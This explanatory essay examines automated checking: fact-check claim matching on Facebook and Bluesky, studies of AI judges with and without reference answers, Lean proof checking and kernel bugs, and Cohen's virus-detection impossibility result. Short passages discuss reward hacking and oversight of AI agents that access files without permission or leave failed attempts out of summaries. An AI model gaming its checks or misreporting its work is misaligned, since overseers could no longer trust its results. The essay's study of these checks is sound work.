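Fact-checkers were using claim matching well before current language models. Poynter (2020) described Squash, Duke University's experimental program, which turned television captions into text and compared politicians' statements with a database of fact-checks. It aimed to check speeches almost instantly, but a person still had to help decide whether to show its results. Full Fact in Britain matched television subtitles against its own articles, and Chequeado in Argentina scanned the national media with a similar tool.

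Full Fact also compared unchecked statements with official statistics, and its head of automation warned that even those statistics could mislead. The UK murder rate jumped in 2003 because that year's figures included murders that a serial killer had committed years earlier. A program could match the number and still support a false claim that the country had suddenly become more violent.

A more recent tool leaves the decision to the reader. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes software that compares text on a web page with a Database of Known Fakes. If a match scores above a set threshold, the reader sees a link to the original fact-check.

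Facebook, now Meta, has used matching on a far larger scale. From 2016, it paid independent organisations to check posts, and its software then looked for near-identical copies and labelled them too. In one case it publicised, the company used a French fact-check of a supposed stroke treatment to find more than 1,400 links containing the same claim.

Columbia University researchers found that the system missed many copies, according to *Five Days of Facebook Fact-Checking* (2020) in the *Columbia Journalism Review*. They looked for posts repeating more than 70 claims that Facebook's American partners had debunked in the first five days of October 2020, when Donald Trump was being treated for COVID-19. They found over 1,100 such posts on Facebook and Instagram. Fewer than half had a fact-checking label, and only two of 23 copies of one meme had one.

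Small changes to a post were often enough to avoid a label. One meme listed states that had supposedly dropped mask rules, and a copy went unlabelled after somebody changed "WY" to "Wyoming". Adding a sticker to a picture or cropping it could also work. Some fact-checkers matched the missed copies by hand, and one organisation had an employee whose job was to attach old verdicts to new posts.

The study is six years old, and today's models would easily handle "Wyoming". It also covered only posts that the researchers could find, so it doesn't give an overall miss rate. But many of the missed posts were close copies, which suggests that Facebook's failures came less from the difficulty of judging claims than from how widely it searched and how strict a match it required.

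Meta has since ended the programme in the United States, a decision its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced in January 2025. The company now relies on its own version of Community Notes there. Notes appear on twice as many posts a day as fact-checks did, according to Meta, but mostly on different claims. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked at Instagram posts that the news agency AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0 percent had a note, compared with 20.5 percent of the posts on X that AFP had checked. AFP had already reached a verdict on the other Instagram posts, but Instagram didn't show it.

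Meta's older fact-checking programme still runs in Latin America, where 14 organisations took part in September 2026, according to the fact-checking network LatamChequea (2026). That month Meta announced tests of Community Notes in 16 countries in the region, which could lead it to replace the programme gradually. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, asked it to keep both, as reported in The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

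### Giving a model the answer

Checking a political claim becomes much easier when the verdict is already on file, as DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) show in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on 6,137 claims that PolitiFact had rated between 2007 and 2024. The models had to choose among PolitiFact's six ratings, from "true" to "pants on fire", or answer "not enough information".

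In the first condition, each model received only the claim and the name of whoever made it, though some could also search the web. In the second, the models also received summaries of PolitiFact articles. The researchers had used GPT-3.5 to summarise 24,451 articles and stored a vector for each summary. For every claim, the software retrieved the three, six or nine nearest summaries. The table gives macro-F1 for five of the models.

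| Model | No summaries | Six summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o Search (web search) | 0.76 | 0.92 |

Without summaries, the standard models, which had neither web search nor special training in reasoning, scored between 0.14 and 0.32. Reasoning models did only slightly better, and one did worse. Web search helped OpenAI's models a great deal but didn't help Google's, which almost never cited a source.

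The summaries made a very large difference, but the database included PolitiFact's article on the very claim being tested, and every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The right summary was among the six nearest for 98 percent of claims, so a model was usually given the correct rating and needed only to match the claim to its summary and copy the verdict. The experiment shows that language models can do this well, but not how well they would check a claim that PolitiFact had never examined.

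DeVerna and colleagues conclude that these models are limited mainly by their access to the right information, not by their ability to reason about it. That may be true, but this experiment can't establish it, because the information included the fact-checkers' conclusions. A better test would remove the article on the tested claim and leave the rest of the database in place. Web search raises the same problem. Even without the summaries, GPT-4o Search linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in 46 percent of its answers. *RW-Post* (2025) addressed this by discarding search results with terms such as "snopes" or "politifact" in their web addresses.

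The low scores without summaries also need cautious interpretation, because a model had to reproduce PolitiFact's exact rating. It lost credit for answering "false" when PolitiFact had rated the claim "pants on fire", though professional fact-checkers might also disagree on which of the two applies. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so their unaided scores are weak evidence of how models from late 2026 would perform.

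The more recent Japanese test by Niwa and colleagues better shows how much evidence helps when it doesn't include a verdict. The deciding passage raised the two commercial models' macro-F1 by 0.22 and 0.15, while GPT-4o's score in the PolitiFact experiment rose by 0.64. The tests used different claims and rating scales, so the gains aren't directly comparable, but the gain was much larger in the PolitiFact experiment, where the evidence included the verdicts.

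The models also handled failed searches badly. They were told to answer "not enough information" if no summary was relevant, but they often gave a rating anyway. When they did decline to answer, the summaries often included the right one. Because the database covered nearly every claim, this hardly affected the scores. It would matter much more on a platform where most claims are new.

### The first time a claim appears

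Claim matching can apply an existing verdict to later copies of a claim, and there are often many copies. In the Bluesky study, 140 of the 340 claims from X appeared at least once on Bluesky, and one matched 31 posts. The annotators identified 916 matches, counting a post once for each claim it repeated. In 438 of these, volunteers on X had already approved a note by the time the Bluesky post appeared, so a matching system could have attached the note immediately.

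In the other 478 cases, the Bluesky post came first. About two-thirds of these could have received a note within a day, but much of a post's spread happens sooner. Earlier research cited by Arora and colleagues found that a typical note on X appears 18 hours after the post, while a post gets half its reposts in about six hours on average. Faster matching can't shorten the wait for the first note, because there is nothing to match until somebody has checked the claim.

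Matching also repeats whatever the first checker decided. A program that retrieved *The Washington Post*'s article on Trump's environmental awards would label his claim a whopper, and one that retrieved PolitiFact's would label it half true. If the original verdict is wrong, a better matching system will apply that mistake to more posts.

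## How much does a reference answer help an AI judge?

A correct reference answer helps an AI judge most on questions that the judge couldn't have answered itself. But a reference answer can make the judge worse if it is wrong or if other answers are equally good. The summaries in the PolitiFact experiment usually included the correct verdict, but several other studies have tested less favorable cases by giving a judge the same work to grade and changing only what else it could read.

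### Questions the judge can't answer

For *No Free Labels*, a study of AI judges, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had finance professionals write 160 questions with worked answers. In one, a woman leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023, paying $3,000 at the start of the lease and $9,000 at the end of each lease year. The task is to find the expense for her 2023 accounts. The payments average $10,500 a year, so the answer for nine months is $7,875. A fluent but wrong response might give $3,000, the amount she had paid by the end of 2023.

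The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older test. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people graded each of the 1,200 responses, marking a response wrong if any part was wrong. The researchers dropped the 14 percent of responses where the graders reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models then acted as judges, so the researchers knew which questions each judge could answer.

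In one task, the judge saw a right and a wrong response to the same question and had to pick the right one. The table shows how well three of the judges agreed with the human graders, measured by Cohen's kappa.

| Judge | Could it answer the question? | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Expert's answer as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
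| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

GPT-4o answered about a third of the finance questions incorrectly. It graded responses to those questions poorly without a reference, but with the expert's answer it graded them almost as well as responses to the questions it had answered correctly. The much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B could grade better with the experts' answers than GPT-4o did without them.

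Letting a judge work out its own reference answer first helps only if that answer is right, a pattern *Do Before You Judge* (2025) also reports. A judge whose answer is wrong will mark down correct responses for differing from it, and nobody can tell in advance which questions this will affect. Adding more judges may not help if they make the same mistakes.

Without a reference answer, AI judges tend to be too lenient. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and found that they often gave credit to wrong answers. In some settings, adding a reference reversed up to 85 percent of verdicts, and a sample of human grades mostly supported the changes.

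The judges that Krumdick and colleagues tested all date from 2024. Current models can answer many questions that GPT-4o could not, so they presumably need a reference less often. But they will likely still need one whenever a question is too hard for them, and those are often the questions people most want help checking.

Each finance question and its expert reference answer took about an hour to write and check. Having a person check a model's answer instead takes less work. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges had an average kappa of 0.69 when given the experts' references, 0.61 when given GPT-4o's own answers after people had confirmed them, and 0.46 when given no reference.

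### Wrong references

An unchecked reference can be worse than none. Krumdick and colleagues edited the experts' answers to look the same but reach a wrong result. With these as references, the judges' average kappa fell to 0.21, compared with 0.50 when the reference was a randomly chosen answer to a different question, so a plausible wrong reference did much more damage than an irrelevant one. Flawed references also occur in practice. GPT-4 wrote the original references for the 40 MT-Bench questions, and 15 were wrong or reached the right result by faulty reasoning.

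Some judges noticed that an edited reference was wrong and graded the response correctly anyway. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, studied this behaviour by deliberately swapping references. One question in their collection has the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon as its stored answer. They replaced this with either a plausible alternative, the goalkeeper Jens Lehmann, or a random name from the same collection, such as Joyce John II. The judge then graded one response naming Buffon and another naming the replacement. The researchers told the judge to grade against the reference provided, so it should have failed the first response and passed the second.

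The effect was largest for random swaps in SciQ, a collection of science questions. The table shows the share of correct verdicts.

| Judge | Original reference | Swapped reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Half of the responses matched the swapped reference, so a judge that failed everything would have scored 50 percent. GPT-4o did no better. Across the judges, the typical error was to fail a response that matched the reference exactly as instructed.

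The judges could follow the instruction. When the researchers swapped in an answer that the judge already believed, the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. The loss was also smaller for facts that change quickly, about which a model probably has weaker beliefs. This may explain why wrong references so easily misled Krumdick and colleagues' judges. Those references concerned difficult calculations, and a judge with no firm belief about the answer has little reason to reject the reference.

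A firmer instruction to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's loss on SciQ from 49 points to 34, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66. Larger models were no more reliable. GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B, both from 2025, did much better, so the largest losses came from an older generation of judges.

A judge can be right to overrule a reference, such as one that gives Joyce John II as a goalkeeper. But a judge that relies on its training data over the reference will also reject a correct reference that is newer than that data, and whoever maintains the answer key may not find out.

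The problem seems less common in ordinary grading. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports one error in a hand check of 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the response said the two children have no names. This is true, so the judge passed it, although the reference answered a different reading of the question.

### A match says more than a non-match

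Even when every stored answer is correct, the list may be incomplete. If the answer key for "Who wrote *Huckleberry Finn*?" contains only "Mark Twain", a program that looks for an exact match will reject "Samuel Clemens".

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared exact matching with human grades for 141 short answers to factual questions.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
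|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the answer key | 67 | 0 | 67 |
| Doesn't match | 48 | 26 | 74 |

Every answer that matched was correct, but so were 65 percent of the answers that didn't match, so a non-match was only weak evidence that an answer was wrong. The program rejected correct answers because their wording was different, the list was incomplete, or the stored answer was partly wrong.

The sample had only 26 wrong answers, so the true rate of false acceptance could be as high as about 11 percent. In a later test of 384 answers from older systems, including ChatGPT, exact matching accepted about 1 percent of wrong answers and rejected 82 percent of correct ones.

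A looser rule accepts any response that contains the stored answer, so it would accept "It wasn't Mark Twain" if the stored answer were "Mark Twain". In the first sample, this rule rejected 19 correct answers instead of 48, but it accepted two of the 26 wrong ones.

An AI judge can recognise a paraphrase but still has trouble when the list of reference answers is incomplete. On 624 answers that Feng and colleagues used to develop their method, a judge that compared each answer with the reference answers wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66.

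The new system trusts an answer that matches the reference and checks one that doesn't against facts from Wikipedia. It searches using only the question, so that a wrong answer can't influence the search. On new answers, the best of the older methods withheld 20 percent of the credit that correct answers deserved, and the new system withheld 8 percent. But credit given to wrong answers rose from 3 percent to 7 percent. The new system also cost about four times as much, and the simpler judge was still more accurate on answers that the original answer key had marked as correct. Looking up facts was worthwhile mainly where the key had rejected an answer.

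*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026), a paper on training AI models, uses a similar procedure to grade answers to search questions. If an answer exactly matches the answer key, the program accepts it without using an AI judge. Otherwise, GPT-5.6 Luna judges the answer.

Wrong rejections can affect later decisions as well as test scores. Suppose a company is choosing between two methods of estimating how confident its AI system should be. For a particular correct answer, one method gives 100 percent and the other gives 72 percent. A standard score is the square of the gap between the estimate and the truth, so lower is better. The first method gets 0 and the second gets 0.28², or about 0.08. If the answer key wrongly marks the answer as incorrect, the scores become 1 and 0.72², or about 0.52, and the less confident method looks better.

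In their first sample, Feng and colleagues found that the methods that looked best under exact matching did worse than the models' original confidence estimates when judged by the human grades. If a system had shown users only answers with at least 80 percent confidence, the chosen methods would have withheld 57 more correct answers per 100 than the original estimates, but only about 8 more wrong ones. In a second sample, the difference was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

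### When a record is silent

An incomplete record can mislead a judge. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested this in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* using RFCs, the numbered documents that set out technical standards for the internet. A newer RFC often replaces an older one, and a public index records the replacement. They took 48 such pairs and wrote answers that cited the older document after it had been replaced. Four AI judges had to spot the error.

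The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, but the researchers had removed any sentence that stated the replacement. In most conditions the judges also saw a line from a record of replacements. When the record was correct, each judge caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors. A lookup in the same record would have caught all 48, so this result gives little evidence about the judges' own ability to check.

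The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record. The table shows how many of the 24 affected errors each judge caught.

| Judge | Documents only | Record says "in force" | Record says "no replacement recorded" | "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
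| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record, even though it had the same documents both times. The wording "no replacement recorded" was true, but the judges took it to mean that no replacement existed. This is the same mistake as treating an answer's absence from an incomplete answer key as proof that the answer is wrong.

The warning restored most of the lost detections for three of the judges, but it also brought back false alarms. With the incomplete record and no warning, GPT-5.5 flagged none of the 48 documents that a newer document had updated but not replaced. With the warning, it flagged 8, the same number as when it had no record. The judges seem to have gone back to relying on the documents instead of weighing them against the record.

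The judges' trust in the record was arguably reasonable, since nobody had told them it was incomplete. The bigger concern is that they usually gave no sign that the record and the documents conflicted. Gemini raised no objection in any of its 23 misses with the "in force" wording. When Shah and colleagues added a way to report such conflicts, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 errors, and no other judge used it for more than three.

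These judges are newer than most of those that overruled swapped references, and they made the opposite mistake of relying too much on the reference. GPT-5's tendency to follow a reference is useful only if the reference is reliable. The test was small, with 24 errors in each set. A second random deletion gave the same overall result, but the differences between individual judges could easily change with other documents.

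### Showing the judge the source

A judge may need the material a response was based on more than it needs a reference answer. In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An AI system found three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information to estimate the cost. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

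In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), who work for the AI company Hosho, tested three judges on 1,100 claims. The judges had to decide whether a source document supported each claim. Their balanced accuracy was between 0.57 and 0.59 without the document and between 0.78 and 0.80 with it. Guessing would score 0.50.

A more expensive judge didn't make up for the missing document. Claude Opus 4.8 costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the two scored almost the same without the document. A more capable model might know more facts from its training, but the evidence here was in a text that neither judge could see.

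In a separate test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge was given only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11 percent of the text. It found 98 percent as many errors as it did with the whole source, but made slightly more false accusations. An unrelated source raised the number of false accusations from 12 to 21 per error-free response.

Even the right source doesn't always help. It barely helped with summaries of long documents, where balanced accuracy rose from 0.69 to 0.70. In two tests of translations out of English, the share of errors the judge found was 7 to 11 percentage points lower when it had the source. Most of the numerical predictions that Kumar and colleagues made using a theory of control systems failed, but their main comparison relies instead on labels that other researchers had already published.

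### One reference among many acceptable answers

Many tasks have no single right answer. For example, two people can summarise the same news story accurately but choose different facts. Kumar and colleagues tested what happens when a judge gets one good summary as its reference. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, looked for factual errors in 632 sentences from AI-written news summaries. About half of the sentences contained an error.

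| What the judge saw besides the summary | Correct sentences wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 0.565 |
| A human-written reference summary | 85% | 0.552 |
| The article | 31% | 0.769 |
| The article and the reference summary | 70% | 0.618 |

Giving the judge the article helped a great deal, but adding the reference summary undid most of the improvement. Suppose an article about a flood mentions the number of deaths and a closed bridge, but the reference summary leaves out the bridge. A sentence about the bridge is correct, but a judge that relies on the reference will find no support for it. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge preferred the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than searching an article, but they didn't test this explanation.

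The reference worked very well for questions with one right answer. On 500 pairs of right and wrong answers, the same judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.919 when given the correct answer, 0.852 when given the background text that contained it, and 0.645 when given neither. Part of this advantage is automatic, because a correct response repeats the reference. Both results held when the researchers repeated the runs, but each comes from one collection and one judge.

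There is also evidence that a reference can help with open-ended work. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, asked 11 open models from 2024 to choose the better of two responses to instructions, including requests for summaries. GPT-4o wrote the references for most of the tasks. With a standard prompt and no reference, the judges agreed with human choices 72.3 percent of the time. Two earlier prompts that included a reference but gave little guidance on how to use it raised agreement only to 74.0 and 74.8 percent. When Shi and colleagues explained in detail how to use the reference, agreement reached 79.1 percent.

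Some of that gain came from better instructions, since the researchers' own prompt scored 73.7 percent without a reference. The reference itself probably added about five points.

The judges in the two studies had different tasks, which may explain why the results disagree. In Shi and colleagues' test, the judge compared both responses with the same reference, so a fact missing from the reference could count against either of them. In the news test, the judge decided whether each sentence was wrong, and it often treated a fact missing from the reference as an error. A reference may therefore help show what a good response looks like but be poor evidence that a particular sentence is false.

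### Feedback from an uninformed judge

People often use an AI judge's comments to improve the work, so a bad verdict can lead to a bad revision. Kumar and colleagues asked two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B, to follow instructions that a program could check, such as a word limit. Gemini 2.5 Flash commented on the responses, and the models revised them. A program then counted how many requirements the revised responses met. The researchers ran similar tests on factual questions and arithmetic problems, using only the Llama model.

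| | Requirements met | Factual answers correct | Arithmetic solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| After feedback from an uninformed judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| After feedback from an informed judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| After being told only to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| After an accurate error report | 90% | 81% | 91% |

In the first test, the uninformed judge couldn't see the instructions. Its feedback led the models to meet 90 requirements they had missed and break 331 they had met. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of the 331, and the models broke the other 146 while changing something else. In a smaller sample, further rounds of feedback lowered the share of requirements met from 85 percent to 68 percent after three rounds.

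Hiding the entire task from a judge is unrealistic, so the researchers also showed it the user's request with the specific requirements removed. This resembles judging a chatbot whose operator has given it rules the judge can't see. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 points.

The evidence of harm is weaker for factual questions, where the judge saw the question but not the background text. The models did almost as badly when simply told to revise, so revising may itself have caused most of the harm. On arithmetic, a bare instruction to revise was by far the worst option. The model changed 69 of 265 correct solutions into wrong ones, perhaps because the request implied that something was wrong.

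When Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the feedback, the uninformed judge again made all three kinds of work worse. With full information, it improved them by 7, 16 and 6 points, much more than Gemini had. The revising models were small, and a stronger one might reject an unfounded complaint. Even the informed Gemini judge was unreliable on arithmetic, where only about a fifth of its complaints were justified. The accurate error report, which came from checking the solutions against an answer key, listed only which solutions were wrong, and the model that received it made no correct solution wrong.

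## Which AI oversight tasks can be checked against something fixed?

An overseer can check work against fixed things other than an answer key. Suppose a company has an AI agent repair a fault in its payment software. Software can then run the company's tests, compare the new code with a list of known malicious code, and search the agent's log for files it opened without permission. Checking the code against a style guide that requires "clear" comments is harder, because somebody has to interpret the guide. And if the agent's summary leaves out a failed attempt, no record shows whether the omission was deliberate.

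The table sorts common oversight tasks by what the checker has to work with.

| What the checker has | Task | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| A stored answer or known bad item | Grade an answer with an answer key | The answer agrees with the key |
| | Scan code for known malicious programs | Nothing in the code matches the list |
| | Look for copied training text | No passage is close enough to the stored text |
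| A checking rule | Run a proof checker | The formal statement follows from the axioms |
| | Run software tests | The program gave the expected results on the tested inputs |
| | Apply permission rules to an action log | No logged action broke a written rule |
| Partial guidance | Grade an essay with a rubric | The grader thinks the essay meets the listed criteria |
| | Apply a written policy to a request | The policy allows the request, as the checker reads it |
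| | Check a report's cited sources | The sources appear to support the report, though they may be wrong |
| Nothing fixed | Assess honesty or intent | The checker noticed no sign of deceit |
| | Assess research judgement | The checker found the reasons persuasive |
| | Predict long-term effects | The checker expects no serious harm |
| | Look for new kinds of misconduct | Nothing struck the checker as wrong |

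For some tasks, there is nothing fixed to check against until later. A research plan eventually works or fails, but by then the company has already decided whether to fund it.

### Verifiable rewards

Companies also use automatic checks to train AI systems. A verifiable reward is a training signal computed by such a check, for example by comparing an answer with an answer key or running a software test. The model attempts a problem several times, and the check scores each attempt, often 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Training then makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Nobody has to read the attempts, so the process can run at a very large scale.

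In 2025, Wei argued that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He called this "verifier's law" and listed five conditions that help:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- A computer can check many solutions at once.
- The result of the check closely follows the quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions, instead of only passing or failing them.

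One of his examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. A program can quickly confirm that the small hexagons fit without overlapping, then measure the large one. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that generates and tests many candidate solutions, works on problems of this kind. By contrast, anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it is healthy.

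Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the popular benchmarks of the past decade, nearly all of which were easy to check. This is weaker than it sounds because, as he also says, a benchmark that is hard to check is unlikely to become popular, so there were few to compare. But it is plausible that easy checking helps, since a fast and accurate check gives a model more to learn from in the same time. An inaccurate check can lead to reward hacking, where the model earns a high score without doing what the check was meant to measure.

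Wei also predicted that within a few years AI would solve any solvable problem that met all five conditions. Formal mathematics meets most of these conditions, and AI has since advanced very quickly in that field.

### How far proof checking now reaches

In October 2026, Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is, roughly, a collection of transformations that one can combine and undo, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the theorem gives a complete list of them, with 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), about 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which spans roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

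Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the proof of the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The project took 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of code. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues say in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that Lean's proof checker, the kernel, checked every logical step.

Until recently, people did this work by hand. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and came to about 500,000 lines. Line counts exaggerate the difference, because AI systems often write more than necessary. Hales mentions an AI-written proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions that shrank from about 500,000 lines to 200,000 after pruning.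 Even so, the work now moves quickly. Nine days after the classification, Axiom announced a formal version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry in *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*.

The translation into Lean exposed errors in the published proof of the classification. Most were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and missing conditions, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. Axiom's proof takes a different route. A checker that compared it with the published articles might have marked this as a mistake, but the kernel checked the proof only against the rules of logic.

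Proof checking also removes most of the need to trust the agents. If an agent invents a step that doesn't follow, the kernel rejects the proof, so nobody has to read 43 million lines to find the error. The check can still take a lot of computing power. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard describes trying to check Anthropic's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

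### Is it the right statement?

A proof checker certifies a formal statement, but someone must still confirm that it is the statement people intended. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Buzzard gives a Lean version that replaces "positive whole numbers" with "natural numbers". This version looks right, and Lean accepts it as properly written, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

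Someone would probably notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the false statement. A wrong statement that is provable is more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately wrote one that resembles Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Lean's natural numbers don't include negative numbers, so subtracting 20 from 6 gives 0. Karazoupis replaced the requirement that the two primes add up to the target with a condition based on this kind of subtraction. The primes 3 and 3 then meet the condition for a target of 20, and for every other even target from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the statement follows from the axioms even though it isn't Goldbach's conjecture.

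Some statements take far more reading to confirm than others. For Fermat's Last Theorem, people at Anthropic wrote only the one-line statement, and AI agents wrote the rest of the Lean code. A mathematician who knows Lean can check that line quickly. The classification of finite simple groups is much harder to state because it includes 26 exceptional groups that each need a definition. In his Xena post, Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 lines of AI-written code contain the relevant definitions. At the time, he had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the exceptional groups.

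Buzzard considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a definition described the wrong group, the correct group would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and therefore unprovable. The proof is good evidence against many mistakes, but not all. If a definition were too loose and let in extra groups, the theorem could become easier to prove, as Goldbach's conjecture did in Karazoupis's version.

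Sometimes the formal code doesn't state the paper's main result. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code doesn't include the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said the code proved more than it does, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily assume that the main theorem had been checked.

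The written argument may also differ from the one that the computer checked. OpenAI proved in September 2026 that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up under an outside force. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. The Lean proof establishes the theorem by itself, but anyone who wants to rely on a step in the written proof still has to check that step.

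Lean runs a public leaderboard for AI systems. New problems go through careful review before being added to the benchmark, and software checks the solutions.

### Bugs in the proof checker

A proof checker is software, so it can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel. The proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker, because of an unrelated bug. Nanoda's latest version no longer had that bug, and Lean's developers had a fix for theirs within an hour of the report.

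By October, Lean came with four additional kernels, so users could check the same proof with several programs. Anthropic's Claude models wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision. Claude also proved con-leche consistent. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), this rules out programming mistakes in the kernel but not in the software used to build and run it. Lean's official kernel checked the consistency proof, which assumes that a version of set theory is consistent. The chain of checks therefore still ends in something people accept without proof, as a fact-checker's chain of sources does. But a few axioms and several short programs are much easier to examine than every witness and survey behind a news report.

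### Why no program can recognise every virus

A proof checker can verify a new proof because its rules cover every permitted step, but a list of known malicious code, like the lists of illegal images, can't be used to detect anything new.

A better detector might analyse what an unfamiliar program would do. In the 1980s, the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that no detector of this kind can be perfect. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) sets out the theory. Cohen defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by modifying them to include a possibly altered copy of itself (3OHA, *Two impossibility results in computer virology*, 2024).

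Suppose somebody has a perfect detector, D, which reads any program and always says correctly whether it is a virus. A programmer could then write a program, V, that works like this:

1. V runs D on V's own code.
2. If D answers "virus", V doesn't infect anything.
3. If D answers "not a virus", V infects other programs.

If D answers "virus", V never infects anything, and if D answers "not a virus", V spreads. Both answers are wrong, so D can't be perfect. The argument doesn't depend on how D works, so a cleverer detector would fail in the same way. Cohen's earlier account, *Cure of Computer Viruses*, calls this program "contradictory-virus".

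The argument also applies to behaviour other than infection. If V deletes a company's records instead of infecting programs, the same steps show that no detector can perfectly predict whether a program will delete records.

The theorem rules out a detector that is right about every program, but one that is right about nearly all the programs people actually run could still exist. A detector could also make only one kind of mistake. If it flagged every program with an instruction that might change another program, it could catch all viruses, but it would also flag harmless installers and updates. Checking only for exact copies of known viruses produces few false positives but many false negatives.

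Restricting the programs or the question can help too. If a computer runs only programs that cannot change other programs, none of them can spread as a virus. *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result* (Bergstra and Ponse, 2004) proposes a different test, an assessment of security risk that software can carry out for a large class of program behaviours. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) similarly recommends redefining the problem and looking for solutions that work well in practice.

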